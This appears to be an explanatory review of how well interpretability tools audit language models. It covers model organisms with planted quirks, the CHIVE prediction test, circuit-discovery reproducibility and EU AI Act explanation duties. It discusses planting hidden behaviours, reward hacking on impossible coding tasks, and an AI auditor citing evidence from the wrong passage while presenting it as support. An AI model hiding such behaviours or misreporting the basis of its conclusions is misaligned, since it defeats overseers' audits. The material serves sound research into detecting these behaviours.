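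Six of the seven recipes added the quirk to a finished model, using example conversations, invented documents or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers. Each method had two versions, one with only quirk data and one with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. The seventh recipe put the quirk into the preference data that OLMo's developers had used to make the original model, affecting less than 2.5% of the examples, and repeated that whole stage of training. This recipe is the closest of the seven to how a quirk might arise by accident.

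A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk showed it about equally often. *AuditBench* did not control for this. The table gives results for the submarine quirk in OLMo. The last two columns show how much of the logit lens's probability fell on quirk-related words when the researchers applied it to the difference from the original model.

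| Recipe | How often the model shows the quirk | Last layer | Layer before |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO within the original training | 80.5% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| DPO afterwards, mixed data | 77.5% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| DPO afterwards, quirk data only | 74.9% | 20.8% | 10.1% |
| Conversations, mixed data | 76.6% | 16.2% | 0.8% |
| Conversations, quirk data only | 75.2% | 68.7% | 0.3% |

The models behave almost alike, but their scores in the last layer differ by a factor of 20. The model that scores highest in the last layer scores lowest one layer earlier. The judge who picked out the related words knew what the quirk was, which also inflates the scores. The researchers left out the versions trained on documents because an investigator could often spot their quirk from ordinary outputs.

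The lens needed the original model for comparison. When applied to the submarine models alone, it gave related words at most about 0.001% of the probability in these two layers. An auditor of a production model may have no suitable earlier version, and if the behaviour developed gradually, it may be unclear which version to use.

The success of activation oracles also depended on the recipe. An investigator who didn't know the quirk identified it from the oracles' descriptions 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it by one of the seven recipes. Szablewski and colleagues then used those models as teachers, training clean models from the other family on their answers. These students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers, but the investigator identified it only 16.3% of the time, and 5.6% when the teacher had learned it by DPO. The researchers suggest that the usual quirk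 data is written in an unnatural style that makes a model easier to interpret, and that students don't pick up this style because they learn from a teacher's ordinary answers.

Few patterns held across quirks, tools and models. Quirks put into the original training were usually among the hardest to find with activation oracles and steering. Mixing in unrelated data lowered the oracles' success in two of eight comparisons in OLMo, raised it in two and made little difference in four. So mixing, Minder and colleagues' remedy, can't be relied on to make a test realistic. The random order of the training data probably doesn't explain the variation, because three different orders gave similar scores. But the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk, which the tools rarely found anyway.

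Small models may not reveal much about deception in a frontier system. A tool's success on one model organism is weak evidence that it will work on other models with the same behaviour, and even weaker evidence that it will work on models that nobody deliberately gave a quirk.

### Damaged model organisms

Planting a behaviour can also harm a model in unrelated ways. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) warns that a model organism may become less coherent and capable, and so less like a model a company would release. The post tests several public collections of model organisms, including AuditBench's, for general knowledge, instruction-following and unnecessary refusals.

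In *How to train your model organism*, Xilin Wang, David Bau and Byron Wallace propose three criteria for a realistic model organism:

- It shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and not when it is absent.
- It keeps the original model's knowledge and its quality in conversation.
- Its written reasoning and its activations look natural.

The score for naturalness of reasoning depends on how often a language model can tell whether the model organism or the original model wrote a solution to a school maths problem. If the judge is right a fraction $a$ of the time, the score is $2(1-a)$, which is 1 if it can only guess and 0 if it is always right. The score for activations falls as a larger share of the words decoded from Minder and colleagues' trace relate to the planted behaviour.

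The researchers applied these criteria to 80 of the Pando models that decide whether to buy a car without giving reasons. Conversation quality was 85.7% of the original model's. Naturalness of reasoning was only 46.7%, because the judge was correct about 77% of the time. But the activations contained almost no readable trace of the training, so narrow fine-tuning doesn't always leave one. When the researchers planted the same rules by DPO, the judge was correct only 53 to 58% of the time, and conversation quality rose to about 94% of the original's.

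They then repeated Pando's test on both sets of models, using nine methods, two of which were simple baselines. The logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and conversation had recovered most. Changes in the validation scores accounted for 25% of the variation in its improvement, beyond what the complexity of the rule explained. Circuit tracing showed a weaker link that depended on a few individual models, and the other seven methods showed no reliable link. Across 19 of the OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens also tended to score higher on models with more general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

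So damage may make the logit lens look worse than it is, whereas the traces that Minder and colleagues found make several tools look better. The evidence about damage is only correlational, and the correlations don't all run in the same direction. Wang, Bau and Wallace also trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to let a patient's race, gender or age bias their medical answers. They examined 163 of these with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that allows for changes in how successive layers represent information. It revealed more about the racial bias in models with better medical knowledge (correlation 0.49), but less about the gender bias in models that were better at conversation (correlation −0.40). An auditor therefore can't allow for damage just by raising or lowering a tool's score.

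The proposed remedy is to average the model organism's weights with those of the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}.$$

In one model with the age bias, reducing $q$ from 1 to 0.8 barely changed how often it gave biased answers, but at 0.6 and below it gave them too rarely to meet the researchers' threshold. Medical accuracy and naturalness of reasoning rose as $q$ fell. Merged models had the best combined validation score for each of the three biases.

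They also advise against mixing in chat data without a specific need. Mixing it in made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, partly because the models copied the style of the chat data. In one case, 11.1% of reasoning samples used bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

These checks can expose a badly damaged model organism, but a model that passes them isn't necessarily realistic. They measure closeness to the original model, whereas a model that picked up a bad behaviour over months of training might also have changed in many other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace acknowledge that the checks are only proxies and that researchers could optimise for them too hard.

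### Behaviours that nobody planted

A more direct approach is to test tools on behaviours that arose naturally, but nobody knows the true causes of these behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by using counterfactual simulatability, a standard that counts an explanation as good if it helps someone predict what the model would do with a changed input. Researchers can check such a prediction by running the model on the changed input.

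The CHIVE system (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) starts with thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers, then runs about 10 to 15 experiments to find out what causes it. In each experiment, it edits the prompt and collects another 30 answers.

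In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function takes a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies it by the first input, rounds down and adds the second input. For randomNum(10, 2), this gives a whole number from 0 to 9, plus 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma usually described these steps correctly, but in 26 of 30 answers it said the result would be between 2 and 9. After CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in 1 of 30 answers.

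| Change to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | 17% |
| Rename only "min", to "offset" | 7% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment that explains what each input does | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |

The other edits support the conclusion that names suggesting a range misled Gemma. The names "upper" and "lower" also cause many errors, while removing the rest of the script makes no real difference. Karvonen and colleagues accept that many of CHIVE's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so they use only the measured effects of the edits to score tools.

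They derived up to four claims from each investigation. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved it by 15 or less. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits the investigator had thought worth trying. A second AI, the predictor, reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that each claim is true. It can also call one interpretability tool up to five times.

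The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
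| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3 8B, with or without written reasoning. It also held when the researchers removed their quality filters, which raised the number of claims about Gemma to 4,433. They also varied how many calls the predictor could make and how much each call returned. At every setting, Opus's score with a tool ranged from 0.012 below to 0.004 above its score without one, and none of these differences could be distinguished from zero.

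The tools did change the predictor's yes-or-no answer on 8 to 16% of claims, mostly towards predicting no effect. With the natural language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The predictor received an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). The figure was still only 1.2% when the researchers checked descriptions of every token in the conversation. Vaguer hints were common, but added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation.

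Some descriptions were misleading. In one case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" although the user hadn't named one. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder's descriptions, the predictor had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

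Karvonen and colleagues think that tools do better in auditing games because a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept that doesn't belong. If a model has been trained to hide a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active but appears nowhere in the conversation. In the randomNum case, the names "max" and "min" are already in the prompt, and the predictor has to determine whether they caused the mistake.

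### What CHIVE leaves out

CHIVE is the best test so far on natural behaviours, but it covers only some of the interpretability methods an auditor might want to use. It allows tools that read activations but excludes steering and activation patching, because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to predict. In the rest of interpretability research, however, interventions provide the strongest evidence. CHIVE also didn't test gradient-based tools, which helped most in Pando.

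CHIVE also looks for causes in the prompt. A hidden goal may affect a model's answers to almost any prompt, so there might be no single phrase to edit. An edit also can't easily show whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues see their result mainly as a warning about such cases, since a tool that can't identify a simple cause may do no better with an obscure one. That is reasonable, but a tool that is bad at judging the effect of an edit might still be good at detecting a persistent goal.

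The comparison is also demanding because the predictor without tools is a very capable model that reads the whole conversation, which contains most of the relevant clues. White-box tools have more room to help when the conversation is uninformative or misleading. Anyone who can run the model can answer CHIVE's own questions without a tool by trying the edit.

An auditor might also use a tool to think of hypotheses, which CHIVE doesn't test. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that tools help much with this when the strange behaviour is already known. They took four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested a cause, and gave older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the models named the same cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. But the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have influenced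 what they mentioned. The experiment also didn't test behaviours that nobody has noticed yet.

CHIVE differs from an auditing game in both the task and the origin of the behaviour. Natural language autoencoders helped an investigator find a planted motive in an auditing game, but they didn't help predict the effects of edits in CHIVE. They might have failed to help with prediction on planted behaviours too. The contrast gives reason to doubt that success in auditing games transfers, but it doesn't establish whether the task or the behaviour's origin caused the difference.

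### What would show that results transfer?

To isolate the effect of a behaviour's origin, researchers could test the same tools on the same task with both planted and natural behaviours. For example, they could run CHIVE on model organisms, choosing planted behaviours that are about as common and as hard to predict from the conversation as the natural ones. If the tools helped only with the planted behaviours, their origin would probably explain the difference. Equal help with both would be a reason to trust auditing games more.

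A tool should also keep its advantage across training recipes, including the hard cases where the quirk is part of the original training or comes from a teacher model. If it fails here, there is little reason to expect it to work on natural behaviours, though success wouldn't prove that it does.

More convincing evidence would come from natural behaviours whose causes researchers can confirm in the training data. One of the four published cases was of this kind. A model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian because someone had translated the prompts in some of its training data into English but not the answers. Models with public training data, such as OLMo, would let outsiders look for more such cases. They could record what a tool suggests before anyone searches the data, then remove the suspected examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. They would need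 to report every attempt, including false alarms and causes the tool missed, and compare the results with those of an investigator who had only the model's outputs. Retraining a frontier model would be very expensive, so the first tests will probably involve small models or a single late stage of training.

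## Would two competent auditors reach the same conclusion?

Two competent auditors who used circuit discovery on the same model could easily reach different conclusions, because the result depends on settings that they could reasonably choose differently. Agreement between them wouldn't prove their explanation true, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is consistent but wrong. But if their conclusions contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a regulator who receives only one of them can't notice the contradiction.

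### Thousands of ways to analyse one model

In August 2026, Mahale measured this disagreement for GPT-2 small on the Mary task. The study combined seven analytic choices:

- the discovery objective, which the search uses to score connections (seven options)
- the ablation (seven options)
- the kind of corrupted sentence, for the five ablations that use one (four options)
- the metric for evaluating the circuit (four options)
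- the threshold that determines the circuit's size (three options)
- the wording of the prompts (two options)
- the random seed, which determines the sample of prompts (five options)

A specification is one complete set of these choices. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run. The choices gave 18,480 specifications, but one objective always crashed in the software library the study used, leaving 15,840.

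A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act. The main version gives the circuit's location (mostly early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale avoided using a language model for this step because it would have added its own variation.

Two numbers summarise how much the statements agree. The flip rate is the chance that two specifications, picked at random, give different statements. The modal share is the share of specifications that give the commonest statement. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications give statement $c$, then

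$$\text{flip rate} = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}, \qquad \text{modal share} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}.$$

Suppose ten specifications split 4, 3 and 3 among three statements. Of the $10\cdot 9=90$ ordered pairs, $4\cdot 3+3\cdot 2+3\cdot 2=24$ agree. The flip rate is $1-24/90=0.73$, and the modal share is 0.40.

The real results were very close to this example. The flip rate was 73.2% and the modal share was 41.1%. The most common statement described a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the second most common, at 28.5%, described a sparse circuit in the late layers. Mahale says these two statements contradict each other. That may be slightly too strong, since the circuit that Wang and colleagues described has heads in early, middle and late layers. Each statement could therefore describe part of one mechanism, but a regulator who read only one would not infer the other.

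The circuits themselves had little in common. In the median pair, only 4% of the edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in both.

The table shows how often statements still differed when both specifications shared one of the seven choices.

| Choice that both specifications share | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Kind of corrupted sentence | 70.9% |
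| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |

Standardising the metric helps most, but most of the disagreement remains. A standards body could easily standardise the wrong thing if it looked only at circuit size. Ablation and the kind of corrupted sentence, in combination, explain 78.8% of the variation in size, while the metric explains 0.7%. The body would therefore start with the ablation, which hardly affects how often the statements differ.

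Comparing only circuits of the same size lowers the flip rate much more, to 27.1% if the statement also leaves out size and gives only the location. Size isn't one of the seven choices, because it results from the others, but a standard could prescribe it directly. However, the 27.1% figure is low partly because more than a third of the circuits had 5,000 or 10,000 edges, and circuits that large always produced the same statement. At each smaller size, the flip rate for the main version of the statement was between 34% and 58%.

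### When is a statement stable enough to file?

Mahale proposes that a company should file a statement only if

$$\text{modal share} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of dissenting specifications that the regulator will tolerate. Tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% require modal shares of 95%, 90% and 80%, so the 41.1% result fails all three. The simplest version, meant for a person affected by an automated decision, allows only two possible statements, and it fails too, with a modal share of 72.9%.

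To apply the rule, a company would list every setting a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. It would then run all the specifications and report the modal share, the flip rate and how many specifications produced nothing. The rule is practical because the regulator wouldn't have to decide which settings are correct.

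Even under this rule, two analysts who each picked a specification at random would disagree 32 to 36% of the time at a modal share of 80%, depending on how the other 20% split. The company also draws up the list of settings and could leave out those that give awkward answers, so someone independent would have to check the list.

### How far does the result reach?

The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, but hadn't run that experiment when the paper came out.

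In 52.3% of the specifications, no circuit size met the threshold, so they produced no circuit. The failure rate was 0.3% for specifications that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output changes when the circuit is removed, and 77.9% for those that used sufficiency. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the intended 25%.

Many of the surviving circuits are also poor. A third have only ten edges, and the smallest circuits got about 51% of sentences right, which is roughly chance for a choice between two names. A competent analyst would probably reject such a circuit before filing a report. The flip rate also counts every specification equally, whereas real analysts tend to choose popular settings. For both reasons, two real auditors might agree more often than the headline figure suggests.

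The flip rate also depends on the program that writes the statements. Moving the boundaries between the size classes changed the rate only a little, to between 70% and 77%, but dropping size from the statement lowered it to 57.3%. None of the statements describes an algorithm, such as "The model finds the repeated name and outputs the other one." A statement like that might be much more stable than a claim about layers, and a regulator would learn more from it.

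Statements from discovered circuits differed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for circuits of the same size made of random edges. So the method finds something real about the model, but not reliably enough for two auditors to give the same description.

### Sampling noise and real variation

Part of the disagreement between circuits is ordinary sampling error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate, much like the result of an opinion poll. Let $S(e,x,x')$ be the change in the output when edge $e$ takes its value from the corrupted input $x'$ while the model processes $x$. Researchers want the average effect over all such pairs of inputs, but they can only average over a sample:

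$$\mu_e=\mathbb{E}\big[S(e,x,x')\big], \qquad \hat\mu_e=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}S(e,x_i,x'_i).$$

A selection rule then keeps the edges with the largest estimates. When many edges have similar estimates, a small error determines which ones it keeps.

In GPT-2 small, the researchers measured the edges' effects exactly and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. With EAP's gradient-based estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, a sample of 100 inputs leaves a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is accurate enough to identify a very important edge, but not to rank two edges whose effects differ by 5%.

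Méloux, Portet and Peyrard resampled each dataset 100 times, with replacement, and repeated the circuit search on each sample. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. Overlap was higher for newly generated datasets (0.79) and paraphrased prompts (0.80), although the paraphrasing test left out one task. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples exceeds 0.8.

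The method's settings also affected which circuit it found. On the task of completing a range of years, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct that were about equally accurate, failing to match the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs. But one circuit had 28 edges and the other had 10, and they shared only three. On the Mary task, the circuits from every configuration failed to match the model on at least 69% of inputs, so the instability there is partly due to circuits that were too small to work.

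More data and better approximations could reduce this kind of error, but they can't help if several explanations fit equally well even with unlimited data. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that only some of the variation is fixable. Their new scoring rule, CEAP, follows each activation more closely as the input changes, and its circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as those from EAP-IG. But the circuits for individual sentences still differed between sentence patterns. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for making verbs agree with their subjects fell into two groups with almost no overlap.

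Two auditors who phrased their test sentences differently could therefore report different circuits and both be right. Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. Their results cover three simple tasks in small models, which is weak evidence for such a general conclusion but a good reason for an auditor to state which phrasings a circuit covers.

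A procedure can even guarantee some stability in advance. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete random examples from a dataset, search for a circuit in what remains, repeat this 1,000 times, and keep only the edges or components that the search selects consistently. If the procedure deletes each example with probability $p$ and requires agreement above $\tau$, the certified decisions provably survive any

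$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or replacements of examples, with 99.9% confidence. For $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, $r$ is 1. Larger datasets allow more deletion and therefore stronger guarantees, up to 59 changes. On the Mary task, the certified circuit was as accurate as the ordinary one with 58% fewer edges.

This is an improvement, but the guarantee covers only changes to the examples. In Mahale's study, using the same sample of prompts lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Two auditors who certified circuits with different metrics could still contradict each other.

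### Different circuits, same computation

Two auditors might also find different circuits that do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using words of varying frequency in the training data. When they repeated the search with a new sample of words of the same frequency, the average overlap between circuits was 0.80 in the smallest model but only 0.39 in the largest.

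The circuits weren't specialised for rare or common words, although they appeared to be. Edges found for only one frequency range improved performance on the other ranges 81 to 97% as much as on that range. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most of the ranges achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small transformers to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference, so the tests can find real specialisation. They didn't look for specialisation in individual token positions or features.

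*CircuitSteer* (2026) reports a similar pattern for steering. Circuits in Gemma 2 2B from two different samples of examples overlapped by 0.58 to 0.77, but the steering directions made from them were very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. An auditor who needs only the steering direction can therefore tolerate an unstable circuit.

Mahale anticipated this objection and checked which sentences each circuit got right. Interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of sentences, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, so they agreed barely more than chance would predict. This doesn't settle the objection, because circuits with near-chance accuracy will have unrelated errors. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on about 92% of sentences, and their few errors might come from different ablations rather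 than different mechanisms.

But this objection doesn't justify the statements, because a statement based on the location of one circuit is too specific if many circuits carry out the same computation. An auditor should repeat the search and report only the findings that recur.

### Agreement without truth

A regulator could end the disagreement by prescribing every setting. Two analysts who ran the same code on the same prompts would then file the same statement, but it could still be false. Mahale's random circuits with 1,000 or more edges explained nothing, yet they produced the same statement every time because that many random edges touch all 156 of the model's components. Discovered circuits with 1,000 edges produced different statements 51% of the time.

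A prescribed metric could also consistently select the worse explanation. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then counted how often it gave the same answer as the model on new prompts or, for the year task, how often its completion was correct. The circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on which of four discovery methods produced the circuits.

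The choice of ablation can make this much worse. When Geng and colleagues edited a known circuit for the year task and scored the variants with zero ablation, the worse circuit scored higher in 53.4% of pairs. In those pairs, the higher-scoring circuit did worse on the new prompts by an average of 25.5 percentage points. One cause is that ablating the rest of the model gives the circuit inputs it would never normally receive, so a circuit can score well by compensating for those inputs. Restoring some of the normal signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases.

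Their check on new prompts also ablates the rest of the model, so it compares one imperfect measure with another and can't show which circuit is true. It does show that a regulator can't assume the circuit with the better standard score is the better circuit.

Prescribed settings are still useful because they make results from different companies comparable and prevent a company from trying thousands of specifications and filing the most favorable result. But a regulator should choose the settings by testing which ones recover known mechanisms, since agreement between analysts doesn't show whether they do.

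### Evidence from the wrong case

Auditors can also agree on a conclusion that doesn't depend on the evidence they cite. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tests this with an AI auditor, Qwen 2.5 7B. The auditor read 60 passages from laws and policy documents about AI and wrote structured reports that identified issues and cited evidence. For each passage, Yoo kept the instructions the same and varied the extra evidence in ten ways, which produced 600 reports.

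The internal evidence came from another small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. It included labels of active sparse autoencoder features, words decoded by the logit lens, the effects of steering, and short descriptions based on the feature labels. In the shuffled control, the auditor received evidence in the same format but from a different passage, without being told about the swap.

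Reviewers scored the reports for four of the ten conditions on a scale of 1 to 5, using reference answers they had written without seeing the reports. For misuse of evidence, a lower score is better.

| Extra evidence | Correct | Tied to the passage | Useful | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key sentences and notes from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
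| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor hardly distinguished relevant from irrelevant evidence. It cited an average of 10.13 items per report when the internal evidence came from the right passage and 9.65 when it came from the wrong one. It cited 93.2% of the available autoencoder labels with the right evidence and 95.9% with the wrong evidence. The labels were broad, such as "transparency" or "accountability", so they seemed to fit almost any AI policy.

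In 39 of the 60 shuffled reports, the auditor was mostly right about the passage (scoring at least 4 out of 5 for correctness) but seriously misused the evidence. One report correctly identified a duty of confidentiality but cited evidence about transparency from another passage. Only 3 of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak. A reviewer who checked only the conclusions would have approved these reports despite their worthless citations.

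The wrong evidence lowered correctness from 4.60 to 3.63. But the passage already contained everything the auditor needed, so reports could be right even when their citations were irrelevant. In an audit of a model's hidden behaviour, no such text exists, and wrong internal evidence might do more damage. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that internal evidence is useless in audits of models. The auditor wrote the most useful reports when given both kinds of evidence, but those packages held about 23 items, compared with about 3 for the passage notes alone, so the amount of evidence might explain the gain.

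The auditor is also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Yoo didn't test whether human auditors would make the same mistake. Agreement between reviewers was mixed. On a subset of 20 passages, two reviewers gave the same score only 48 to 56% of the time, though they were within one point in over 90% of cases. They agreed well about misuse (weighted kappa 0.88) but much less about correctness (0.25).

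Anyone could test a real audit with little effort by swapping the auditor's evidence for evidence from another model. If the auditor still reaches the same conclusion and cites just as much evidence, the evidence isn't supporting the conclusion.

Black-box audits also have a repeatability problem. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri, the automated testing program, to look for reward hacking, defined as using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. AI judges scored each conversation from 1 to 10. Giving the AI auditor transcripts of the target model on a related benchmark raised the average score in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one from 1.7 to 6.1. A summary of the benchmark alone produced most of this increase. Giving the auditor a real codebase instead lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8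 in another.

A higher score may mean only that the auditor got better at provoking the behaviour. But two auditors who set up the program differently could still write very different reports about the same model. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on the other two behaviours they tested, obeying harmful instructions and giving in to a user's pressure. Nobody has run a study like Mahale's on black-box audits, so it is unclear which kind of evidence is more repeatable.

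## What do regulators ask for, and what evidence do developers supply?

Regulators require companies to document AI systems, test them and help people understand their outputs, but the main rules do not name an interpretability method or set an acceptable error rate for one. A developer that presents evidence from inside a model therefore chooses the method and how to check it. Even the European Union's rules, which are among the most detailed, leave these choices to the developer.

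### Explaining a rejected job application

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets strict requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. If a company sells software that ranks job applications and an employer uses the ranking to decide whom to interview, the Act calls the software company the provider and the employer the deployer. Hiring software is high-risk because the Act's Annex III lists it, along with systems for uses such as education and law enforcement. A separate list, Annex I, covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

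The provider has to write technical documentation showing that the software complies. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents. Point 2(b) covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise for, and the relevance of its parameters. Point 2(e) covers human oversight, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the outputs.

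Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of such evidence. But a provider could probably comply with point 2(b) without it, because "general logic" comes under design specifications. The provider could write that a transformer takes each application and the job description and estimates how likely a recruiter would be to shortlist the candidate. That would describe the intended design but not what the network learned, such as whether it gives candidates lower scores for a gap in employment.

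The phrase "the relevance of the different parameters" comes closer to what the network learned, but the annex doesn't define it. It presumably means the inputs or settings that matter most, since nobody could describe the relevance of billions of separate weights. A provider would need a way to measure which ones matter most, and the annex doesn't specify one.

The European Commission's *Article 13* also requires the software to be transparent enough for the deployer, here the employer, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and, where applicable, must describe any technical ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output. If the software displays a reason for each ranking, such as "limited experience with Python", the instructions should cover that function.

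"Correct" is the most useful word here for an auditor, because a provider could hardly defend instructions that misdescribe how the software ranks candidates. However, Article 13 gives no test for whether an explanation is correct. It requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, but software that agrees with experienced recruiters 90% of the time could still display the wrong reason for every ranking.

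The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override it and stop it. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". Of these provisions, this comes closest to mentioning interpretability methods, but it doesn't name any specific method.

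Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An explanation could worsen this bias, because a recruiter may trust a bad ranking more when it comes with a plausible reason. Human oversight is meant especially for risks that persist after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). A false explanation could therefore weaken one of the last safeguards against those risks.

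A rejected applicant has a separate right to an explanation under the European Commission's *Article 86*. The employer must explain the software's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" if a decision based on the software has legal or similarly significant effects that the applicant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right doesn't apply to critical infrastructure, where the law provides an exception, or where other EU law already grants the same right.

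BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for the right to explanation. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation should let people recognise and react to violations of their rights. BEUC wants the explanation to include the system's purpose, the types of personal data it used and the specific data about the person.

An employer could supply most of this without examining the software's activations. If the employer says a two-year gap led to the rejection, someone can test this by removing the gap from the application and running the software again. Internal evidence is more useful for violations that the inputs don't make obvious. For example, the software might infer an applicant's ethnicity from a name and postcode. A probe could show that the activations contain this information, but it would take an intervention to show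 that the software uses it.

The Act may also give regulators a basis for requiring companies to validate their explanations. Annex IV requires providers to document their validation and testing procedures, including the metrics used to measure compliance with the Act's other requirements, and to include signed and dated test reports. They must also explain why their performance metrics are appropriate. If a provider relies on an explanation tool to comply with Article 13 or 14, a regulator could reasonably ask which tests the tool has passed. This interpretation would put the burden of proof on the provider, who could dispute it.

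### An explanation due before the documentation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. Articles 13 and 14 and the documentation duty behind Annex IV now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I. The regulation's main reasons for the delay are that standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

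Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the regulation didn't postpone, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. An employer may therefore have to give a rejected applicant an explanation sixteen months before the software company has to supply the information that Article 13 requires. But the postponed rules include the ones that determine which systems are high-risk. An employer might argue that the right to an explanation has no effect until those rules apply, and the text doesn't clearly settle the question.

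Some systems will be exempt from the documentation duty for longer. The high-risk rules will apply to hiring software that a company puts on the market before December 2027 only if the software's design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. An auditor who asks for the Annex IV file on an older private-sector system may find that the company never had to write one.

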